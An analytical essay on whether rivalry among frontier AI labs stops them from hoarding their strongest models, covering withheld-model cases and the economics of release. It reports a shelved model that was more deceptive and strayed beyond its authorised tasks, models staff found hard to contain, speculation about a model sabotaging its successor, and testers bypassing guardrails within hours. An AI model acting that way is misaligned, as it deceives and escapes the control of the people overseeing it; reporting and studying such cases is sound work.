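# Whether rivalry among a few frontier AI labs prevents any of them from hoarding its best models

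## What is capability hoarding, and what would it take for rivals to prevent it?

Capability hoarding means building an unusually strong AI model and withholding it so that only its builder gets the advantage of using it. The companies that build the strongest models have mostly earned their money by selling access to them, and for years hardly anyone expected that to change. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources say that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff are arguing over whether to sell future models to the public at all.

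Those employees gave safety as the reason, so it is necessary to distinguish withholding from hoarding. *Withholding* is any decision not to offer a finished model to outside users, whatever the reason. *Hoarding* is withholding a model to keep the advantage of exclusive use. A company that holds back a model for a month while it repairs a safety flaw is withholding it, but is hoarding it only if the aim is exclusive use.

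### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few would dispute that three American companies fit that description at the end of 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. They regard one another as competitors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest model on general sale, includes a table of test results in which the only outside models come from OpenAI and Google.

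Beyond those three, it is unclear which companies belong to the group. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, looked back on a week around the start of September in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* adds SpaceX and the Chinese developers, and counts perhaps five, six or seven companies at the top.

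Economists call a market like this an oligopoly, meaning it has so few sellers that each must consider how the others will respond. When one of five frontier labs launches a model, cuts a price or holds something back, the other four have to rethink their plans, whereas a wheat farmer who holds back his crop doesn't affect the farmer next door. Such interdependence usually leads to intense competition, but it can also lead to tacit coordination, in which rivals stick to a jointly profitable course without communicating because each expects the others to retaliate if it deviates. Common ownership, where the same investor holds stakes in competing firms, may weaken the rivalry further.

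Fast followers are developers that match the frontier labs some months later at much lower cost. Many of them publish open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back afterwards. By contrast, the weights of most models in the table on Anthropic's page stay on computers that the lab or its cloud partners control, and customers send requests and pay for the answers.

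Followers catch up partly through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This transfers much of the stronger model's skill at a small fraction of the original cost. Selling a model therefore gives competitors a chance to distill it, which a lab can prevent by keeping the model internal.

### From training to general sale

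A company's own staff are the first to use a new model after training ends. Using a model inside the company without releasing it is called internal deployment, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) singled out this stage as largely ungoverned. Some labs now require checks before internal use. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for its GPT-6 Astra model, which tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend and can block internal use. Such checks can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model, built for very long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring access for some staff.

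Before releasing a model, labs use it for their own work as well as testing it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped its engineers before release to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that this stage lasted months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every frontier model therefore goes through a period when only its maker can use it, and hoarding means deliberately extending that period, possibly forever.

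The lab may then move to restricted release, giving access only to selected outside organisations. Before it launched Astra, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first. The last step is general sale, through subscriptions and through an API, which lets other companies send requests to the model from their own software and pay by the amount of text processed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced its current frontier model for both channels at once.

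A single model can be at two of these steps at once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### The forms withholding takes

The plainest form of capability hoarding is refusing to release a model at all, but so far labs have more often delayed release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a public version of Mythos less than three months after a version that only a handful of organisations could use.

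Whether a three-month lead matters depends on how fast the field is moving. Lead time is the calendar time a follower needs to match what the leader has now, and the research speed-up is the factor by which a lab's own AI accelerates its AI research. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum essay about the gap between what lab employees and outsiders can use, borrows numbers from a forecasting model to show how the two interact. When the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold, an outsider using a model three months older gets a 9-fold speed-up, and one using a model six months older gets 3.3-fold. These are projections, and by the essay's own account they probably overstate the gap for people doing other kinds of work. Even so, the same delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress accelerates.

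A lab that releases a model only to selected customers is withholding it from everyone else. A milder form of withholding covers only certain subjects. When a Fable 5.2 customer's question triggers the model's cybersecurity safeguards, most Claude applications answer with the older Opus 4.8 instead, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. High prices and tight usage limits can have a similar effect. A small company that can afford to run a model for only an hour a week has little practical access to it.

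A lab can also distil its best model into a smaller one and sell that. This may be the hardest form of hoarding to notice, because it looks like ordinary progress to customers. A commenter under the forum essay suggested that customers would keep getting models that are better and cheaper than last year's, but never the largest model from the most recent pretraining run (pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training).

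Finally, a lab can hide the model's reasoning. Current models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. The lab can sell the answer but withhold the reasoning, or show only a summary of it. Most customers lose little by this, but a competitor hoping to distil the model loses the most instructive part of the output. Labs take this threat seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety document released with those models, lists stronger protections against unauthorised distillation among OpenAI's changes.

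### Why the motive is hard to see

Labs have at least four reasons to hold a model back. The first is that the model may be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the Astra delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. The second is a government request, which OpenAI gave as its reason for releasing GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners first, in a statement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. The third is scarce computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model. The fourth is competitive advantage. A lab that sells a model able to do the work of software engineers and researchers gives its competitors the same help, as AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025.

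All four look the same to a customer, who can't buy the model. They also overlap. A lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous still gets exclusive use of it, even if it didn't want that. A lab that does want exclusive use can usually find a danger to cite. The lab's motive can also change while it is withholding the model.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued that a model too untrustworthy for the public is even less trustworthy when a lab uses it to build its successor. This implies a way to distinguish hoarding from withholding for safety, since a lab that calls a model too dangerous to release but keeps using it for AI research would show that safety isn't its real reason. The argument is strong where the danger lies in the model's own conduct, such as a tendency to deceive its supervisors. It is weaker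 where the danger is a customer who wants help with a bioweapon, because the lab's own engineers are a much smaller and better-known group. Patel's answer is that monitors too poor to catch the customer would also miss a model sabotaging its successor. That may be true, but it shows that the lab is being reckless, not that it is hoarding.

A lab's use of a model it is withholding is better evidence of whether it is hoarding than the reason it gives, but outsiders rarely see that use. OpenAI's safety document, as Mowshowitz quotes it, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open how many models had already met that threshold inside the company, and what staff were doing with them.

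### The worry, and the reply to it

A capability can concentrate power without being widely adopted. If only one company had a model that could do the work of thousands of researchers, or break into most of the world's software, that company could gain money, discoveries and leverage over other people before selling the model to anyone.

The usual reply is that competition from rivals will prevent hoarding. Frontier models cost enormous sums to train, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, observed that labs recoup much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A lab that doesn't sell its model during those months loses its best chance to recover the money. Its customers can also switch to other models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that use of Chinese open models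 had surged by June 2026, and that two security evaluations found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. A commenter on the forum essay asked how AI companies would keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also rejected the idea of keeping the best models back, telling an interviewer, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

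This reply is good, but it assumes that a lab's income depends on selling access to its best model. Big Technology looked at the same crowded market and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that competition drives down what a lab can charge for access, so a lab with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that nobody else can match.

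### Three tests

The claim that rivals will prevent hoarding can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

A market passes the *release test* if fear of losing customers to rivals makes labs sell their best models sooner than they otherwise would. A release that would have happened anyway is not evidence of this, and neither is the release of a weaker distilled model while the lab keeps the original for internal use.

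The *sole-holder test* asks whether rivalry keeps any one lab from being the only holder of a capability. It requires only that another developer have something comparable, whether or not anyone sells it. The first lab to develop a capability is alone for a while, so the result depends on how long its lead lasts, which has to be measured by comparing models. A common measure for released models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score for each model that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Models that a lab keeps to itself are much harder for outsiders to score.

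The *restraint test* is whether rivalry limits what a holder can do with the capability. Rivals might patch the software flaws that the holder's model could exploit, or sell a similar product for less. They might also do nothing, because they have not noticed or because they are doing the same thing.

General sale also largely passes the sole-holder test, though API customers only rent the capability. The lab can cut them off, and it keeps the version without safeguards. But passing the sole-holder test does nothing to bring about release. Suppose that two labs, Alder and Birch, each finish a model in March that can find a way into almost any company's computers. Both keep it in-house and go on selling last year's model. No hospital or bank can buy the new capability at any price, so the market fails the release test, but it passes the sole-holder test because two labs have the capability.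 Whether it passes the restraint test could depend on whom a lab attacks. Birch can use its own model to find and close the holes in its systems before Alder attacks them. If Alder attacks a hospital, the hospital is safe only if Birch finds out and chooses to help.

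## What have labs held back so far, and did rivals change that?

In April 2026, two frontier labs were in nearly the same position as Alder and Birch. Within weeks of each other, they had models that could break into weakly defended company networks. Anthropic gave its model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, while OpenAI put its model, GPT-5.5, on general sale. Less than seven weeks after OpenAI's launch, Anthropic was selling a version of Mythos to the public. This is the best evidence from any case that a rival can force a release. But Anthropic had built new safeguards in the meantime, and it blocked the hacking capabilities in the version it sold.

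The table covers the main cases that have become public. Labs may have withheld other models without anyone outside finding out.

| Model | Period of withholding | Stated reason | Who had access | When a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | Possible misuse | Research partners | August 2019 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months, to March 2023 | Safety work | Staff and outside testers | Not before release |
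| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | From July 2025, for months | Experimental model | Staff | July 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April to 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 went on sale | Hacking ability without adequate safeguards | About 50 organisations; Anthropic invited about 150 more on 2 June | 23 April 2026, on hacking tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | From 9 June 2026; its successors are still restricted | The same | Vetted organisations | June 2026, by an OpenAI model that was also restricted |
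| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls | No customers | Before the withdrawal, on the task at issue, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | US government request | About 20 companies at first | Before the preview; Mythos 5 had similar hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelved in September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | No customers | Unknown |

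### The cases before 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019, when it published small versions of its text generator GPT-2 but held back the full one for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. Two researchers from Brown University published a replica in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the replica had removed much of the reason to wait, so it is unclear whether a rival or OpenAI's own findings ended the delay. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had held back GPT-2, which proved harmless, as a general precaution, whereas Anthropic faced a specific danger with Claude Mythos.

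OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before it went on sale in March 2023. During that time the company launched ChatGPT on an older model, and no competitor had anything as good as GPT-4.

The third case is slight evidence against the idea that labs release a model once a rival matches it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google announced the same result two days later. Yet in late August, as AI Frontiers noted, OpenAI's model was still months away from public release.

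### How long Mythos was alone

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. For the first time, Anthropic had set aside 24 hours before wide internal use to check that a model would not damage the company's own systems. It kept Mythos from general sale largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills, it explained in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. It added in a footnote that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this.

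On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the restricted release of Mythos. Eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, as would more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical systems. Google was one of the eleven, so a competing frontier lab had access to the model from the start.

Under the terms, partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity work. Mythos was also much better than earlier models at ordinary programming and at helping with research. For those purposes, Anthropic had it almost to itself for the fifteen weeks from 24 February to 9 June. It is hard to say how much Anthropic gained from this. Anthropic judged that Mythos fell short of its policy's threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of AI progress into one, but said it was less confident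 in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that put the two models close in hacking ability.

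The AI Security Institute uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of self-contained security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest puzzles on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos became the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-protected company.

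Ten runs are too few to rank two models. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%, and three in ten with a rate between about 7% and 65%. The puzzle scores are more reliable, but the institute's first write-up had put Mythos at 73% on expert-level puzzles, which suggests that a three-point gap means little. The tests do support the conclusion that both models were well ahead of any earlier model.

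The tie did not last. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute a later version of Mythos Preview, and the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. That difference could be luck. A second simulation, modelled on an industrial control system, is better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead again. The later version completed it in three of ten runs, while GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos had both failed to complete it.

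So within about three weeks of its announcement, Mythos was nearly tied with GPT-5.5 on the sole-holder test, at least for hacking. Anthropic's actual lead time is harder to determine, because its staff had been using Mythos since February and OpenAI's staff must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before customers did.

OpenAI's launch did weaken the case for keeping Mythos restricted, which was that defenders needed time to fix their software before attackers had equally good tools. By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Most of that repair work was still to come when GPT-5.5 went on sale. OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version, but in six hours the institute's testers developed a technique that bypassed them on every malicious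 request they tried. OpenAI then strengthened the guardrails, and the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic might as well have skipped the extra caution.

### What the US government did

Officials were involved in the Mythos release well before they used any legal power. At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied the shortage, with a spokesperson saying in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". The White House's opposition may have slowed the expansion but did not stop it. A month later, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, after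 what it described as several weeks of close work with partners and the government.

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off every customer.

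The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic answered that competitors' products could do the same, and named GPT-5.5 on the day of the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

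This was an argument from parity, that withdrawing a model protects nobody from an ability other companies already sell. It did not get Fable back on the market quickly. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension. The argument may have helped, but Anthropic didn't rely on it alone. By the time Fable returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised officials expanded early access to future models.

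OpenAI met a milder form of the same obstacle. A source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

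OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was required or granted and pointing to a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. By the official's account, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 voluntarily, whereas Anthropic had to obey an order.

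Officials also treated models with similar capabilities differently. While Fable and Mythos were off the market, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists. It scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* could not establish why the update went ahead, but mentioned reports that personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the export directive.

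In June and July, both labs wanted to sell their models, and the government delayed them by two or three weeks. Competition gave the labs a reason to release, but it could not override an official who wanted a delay. Competition also gave opponents of the delays an argument. Axios reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models would hurt the US in its race with China. Whether such complaints shortened either delay is unknown.

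### Did GPT-5.5 bring Fable 5 to market?

The government's interventions explain the gaps in June and July but not the nine weeks before them, when Anthropic went from restricted release to general sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the third of those weeks, and Anthropic may have stopped withholding because that launch left it little to withhold.

If that were so, Anthropic should have released a model of this class soon after 23 April and explained that others had caught up. It waited another 47 days. On 22 May, three weeks after the institute had published its comparison, Anthropic was still saying that it had not released such a model because no company had strong enough safeguards. It also wrote that other companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos, without acknowledging that OpenAI already had. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said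 it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. It may have regarded its newer checkpoint as in a class of its own, but it didn't publicly accept that a rival had removed its reason for waiting.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been waiting until it could sell the model safely. If so, it should have released the model with new safeguards and kept restricting whatever they couldn't make safe. It did both. Fable 5, like the later Fable 5.2, passed questions about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider access. In October Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals to three levels of access, but the professionals still have to apply.

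Anthropic had also described this plan before GPT-5.5 was on sale. On 7 April it said it did not intend to sell Mythos Preview generally but wanted to offer models of the same class to all its users eventually, after testing new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Because Anthropic had announced the plan in April, pressure from a rival isn't needed to explain why it carried the plan out in June.

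Competition might still explain how quickly Anthropic released the model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, when it launched Fable 5, it called its safeguards "robust enough". Anthropic could not have built them in a week, so perhaps the last test results came in between the two statements, or perhaps it had lowered its standard. The UK institute had already made progress towards a general way round the new safeguards in a short first round of testing. Anthropic also admitted that it had wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if this meant blocking many harmless requests. Without a competitor on the market, it might have spent another month or two making the safeguards more precise.

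In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That month began about ten days after the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had caught up. OpenAI's release may have alarmed Anthropic's managers, but one would expect the same staffing change from any company with a big launch a month away.

A more cynical explanation is that Mythos was never as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with critics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, and points out that Anthropic was selling Fable only two months after it said Mythos was too dangerous to release. The institute's independent testers found that Mythos could do things no earlier model could, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. But their tests don't show how much harm selling Mythos in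 April would have caused.

Computing power may have mattered as well. The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. Anthropic said compute was not a constraint, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the company was answering a question about only dozens of additional organisations. Anthropic says Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. If those prices reflect what each model costs to run, Anthropic could not have offered the preview on the same scale with the same chips. Even Fable 5 strained its capacity, and Anthropic planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers separately until it had more.

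The state of the safeguards explains well what Anthropic sold and what it kept back, and capacity explains some of the terms. Pressure from OpenAI could have brought the launch forward by weeks, but that is a guess about what Anthropic would otherwise have done. By the release test, competition was at most partly responsible for the release of Fable 5, and it did not make the hacking skills freely available to the public. OpenAI had matched those skills but, like Anthropic, it reserved the less guarded versions of its models for vetted defenders.

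### When a lab thinks its model is not ready

The Mythos case is harder to interpret because its safeguards were finished, so the lab did not have to choose between selling a model it considered unfit and leaving the market to its competitors. OpenAI faced something like this choice in September 2026. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

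OpenAI had strong competitors at the time. By 6 October, Anthropic's customers included security teams using Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI let its October date pass anyway and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

This is fairly good evidence that competition doesn't automatically force a lab to release a model it distrusts. But it was a weak test of OpenAI's resolve, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and customers waited only a month or two for something better. A lab gives up much less by shelving an improvement to a current product than by shelving a model with abilities that nobody else sells. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

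The accounts that Mills gathered for Axios, published on 24 November, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may soon face the harder choice of whether to keep future models for internal use. The debate began because many employees had stopped believing that their company's strongest internal models could be released safely, after tests in which the models were hard to contain or control. Some thought that the problems were fixable, whereas others wanted to stop training altogether. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

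Neither reply was a promise to sell. Anthropic's reply is close to Patel's argument against using an untrustworthy model in-house, but it leaves open whether the company would release such a model or shelve it.

If the employees are right, two competing labs each had a much stronger model than the ones they were selling, and neither had yet been forced to release it. That would clearly fail the release test if it went on for long, but it is too early to say that it has. Fifteen weeks passed between the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos and the day the public could buy Fable 5. By that standard, a model that staff began using in October 2026 would not be late until mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

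## When does a lab gain more by keeping its best model than by selling it?

A lab deciding whether to release a model has already spent the money to train it, whichever it chooses, so the decision should depend on how much the model can earn from then on, with customers or in-house. The simplest case assumes that competitors don't react to the lab's choice, though in practice they would.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked them to suppose that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and then asked whether labs would release such systems or keep them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The sample wasn't random, because the team invited 182 people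 chosen for their papers, their conference workshops or their connections, and most did not take part.

The most common reason for expecting labs to keep such models was advantage over competitors, which came up in 12 transcripts. Limited computing power came up in 10. Among the reasons for expecting the opposite, financial pressure to release came up in 10 transcripts and government intervention in seven. One researcher could give reasons on both sides, so these counts don't show how many researchers took each side. Only one author sorted the reasons into themes, so the difference between 12 and 10 means very little.

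Seventeen of the study's 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. But of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, only half expected labs to keep them internal. Four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

The 17 researchers described a trend, while the 10 predicted what labs would do with a particular kind of model. A researcher who expects labs to sell a small distilled version and keep the original would agree that internal use is growing, but might not fit either "internal" or "public" on the second question. The denominators also differ, since the 10 are half of the 20 researchers with a clear view but only 40% of all 25 interviewed.

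The interviews took place more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the announcement can't have shaped the answers. The researchers also couldn't have known that OpenAI would sell GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, even though the model meets its own High threshold for AI self-improvement. That release counts against the strongest prediction of secrecy, unless OpenAI was keeping a much better research model for itself.

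### What a lab earns by selling

Dean Ball made his argument about the months after release in response to the government restrictions of June 2026, when Anthropic could offer its latest models only to around 100 listed American companies and agencies (Benedict Evans, 2026). In a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Ball warned that every week of delay shortens that period, and added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. He was moving to OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so his view was not disinterested.

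Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned in the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Figures for a single model weren't available, so they counted everything the company sold. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

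OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. The gross profit therefore covered about two-fifths of that spending before a newer model replaced GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. This supports Ball's claim that the period is short and that a lab recovers a significant part of its costs during it, but it also suggests that a lab may not recover the full cost of a model even if it releases the model promptly.

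Spread over 18 weeks, $2 billion is about $110 million a week. A lab that withholds its newest model doesn't lose all of this, because it can keep selling older ones. OpenAI would still have had GPT-4o and a very popular app. But the lab could also lose more than $110 million for each week of delay if customers who leave for a better model never come back.

Prices matter as much as timing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the best models perform so similarly that they are basically commodities, and that open-source and Chinese developers, who are a few months behind, give away similar models. Such competition gives a lab a reason to sell quickly, but it also reduces the profit it would give up by keeping the model.

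A lab's investors also want sales. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted that once OpenAI and Anthropic listed their shares, public investors would demand growing earnings and wider margins.

Anthropic's finances put it under strong pressure to sell, though not necessarily to sell its best model. The company filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before listing its shares, in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's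 customers can leave at any time, while the commitments remain. Anthropic can't meet those commitments without selling a great deal.

Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz, and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. That margin implies costs of about $15 billion a quarter, which its cash could cover for roughly two years if spending stayed level. A company in that position can't give up sales for good, but it could hold back one model for several months without running out of money.

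The last reason to sell is that customers have expertise and data the lab lacks. A researcher at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they have so much less expertise in every field except AI. A drug company, for example, already employs pharmacologists who can find uses for a better model, while a lab would have to hire them. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* describes a similar obstacle in business software, where the data a lab would need often sits in systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, largely out of its reach. A lab that kept its best model to itself could still learn a few lucrative fields, but it would earn nothing from the model in the others.

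### What a lab gains by keeping

A lab can sell its best model and still use it for research. Faster research is therefore a reason to withhold the model only if selling it would slow the lab's own research or speed up a competitor's.

Selling a model slows research by occupying chips that research could use. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes this as an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a company could have done with the same resource. A lab will run its chips all the time anyway, so serving another customer adds little to its bills. The main cost is losing the experiment or other product that those chips could have run.

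Microsoft's finance chief recently told investors that the company gave new AI chips first to its own Copilot products, then to research, and left the remainder for customers of its Azure cloud service. Azure's growth would have passed 40% if Microsoft had given it all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. The company favored its own products because they had higher margins and kept customers longer. This shows that a large company will turn away paying customers when it has a better use for its chips, although Microsoft was not hoarding, because it still sold the results to the public.

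A sensible lab would keep moving chips from serving customers into research until the last one moved was worth about the same in either use. One former frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That tenfold return may be right for the first chips, which let every engineer run an assistant all day, but it is very unlikely to hold for the last. If every chip were that productive, labs should have stopped serving most customers long ago, yet Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about 40% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models for users.

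A lab short of chips can also free some by limiting free use, while still selling its best model to paying customers. According to the same analysis, free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing power OpenAI used to serve people in 2025.

Apart from the chips, exclusive use is valuable partly because it protects a model from distillation. Stratechery quotes Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It adds that open models distilled in this way make chips more useful to other companies, which then compete with the frontier labs to buy them. The effect on competition for chips is probably small for any one model. Other labs can also still distill whatever the lab sells in place of the model it withholds.

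If a lab sells competitors a model that can do AI research, it loses little when their own models are nearly as good, and more when they aren't.

### Would a lab with a narrow lead stop selling?

The newsletter Big Technology argued in July 2026 that the best choice depends on the size of a lab's lead. One or two labs far ahead should sell their models at a high markup. Several labs that are essentially tied can't charge much for models, so they should sell products built on them. A lab might do best to keep its newest model for its own products only if its lead is narrow. The newsletter judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position.

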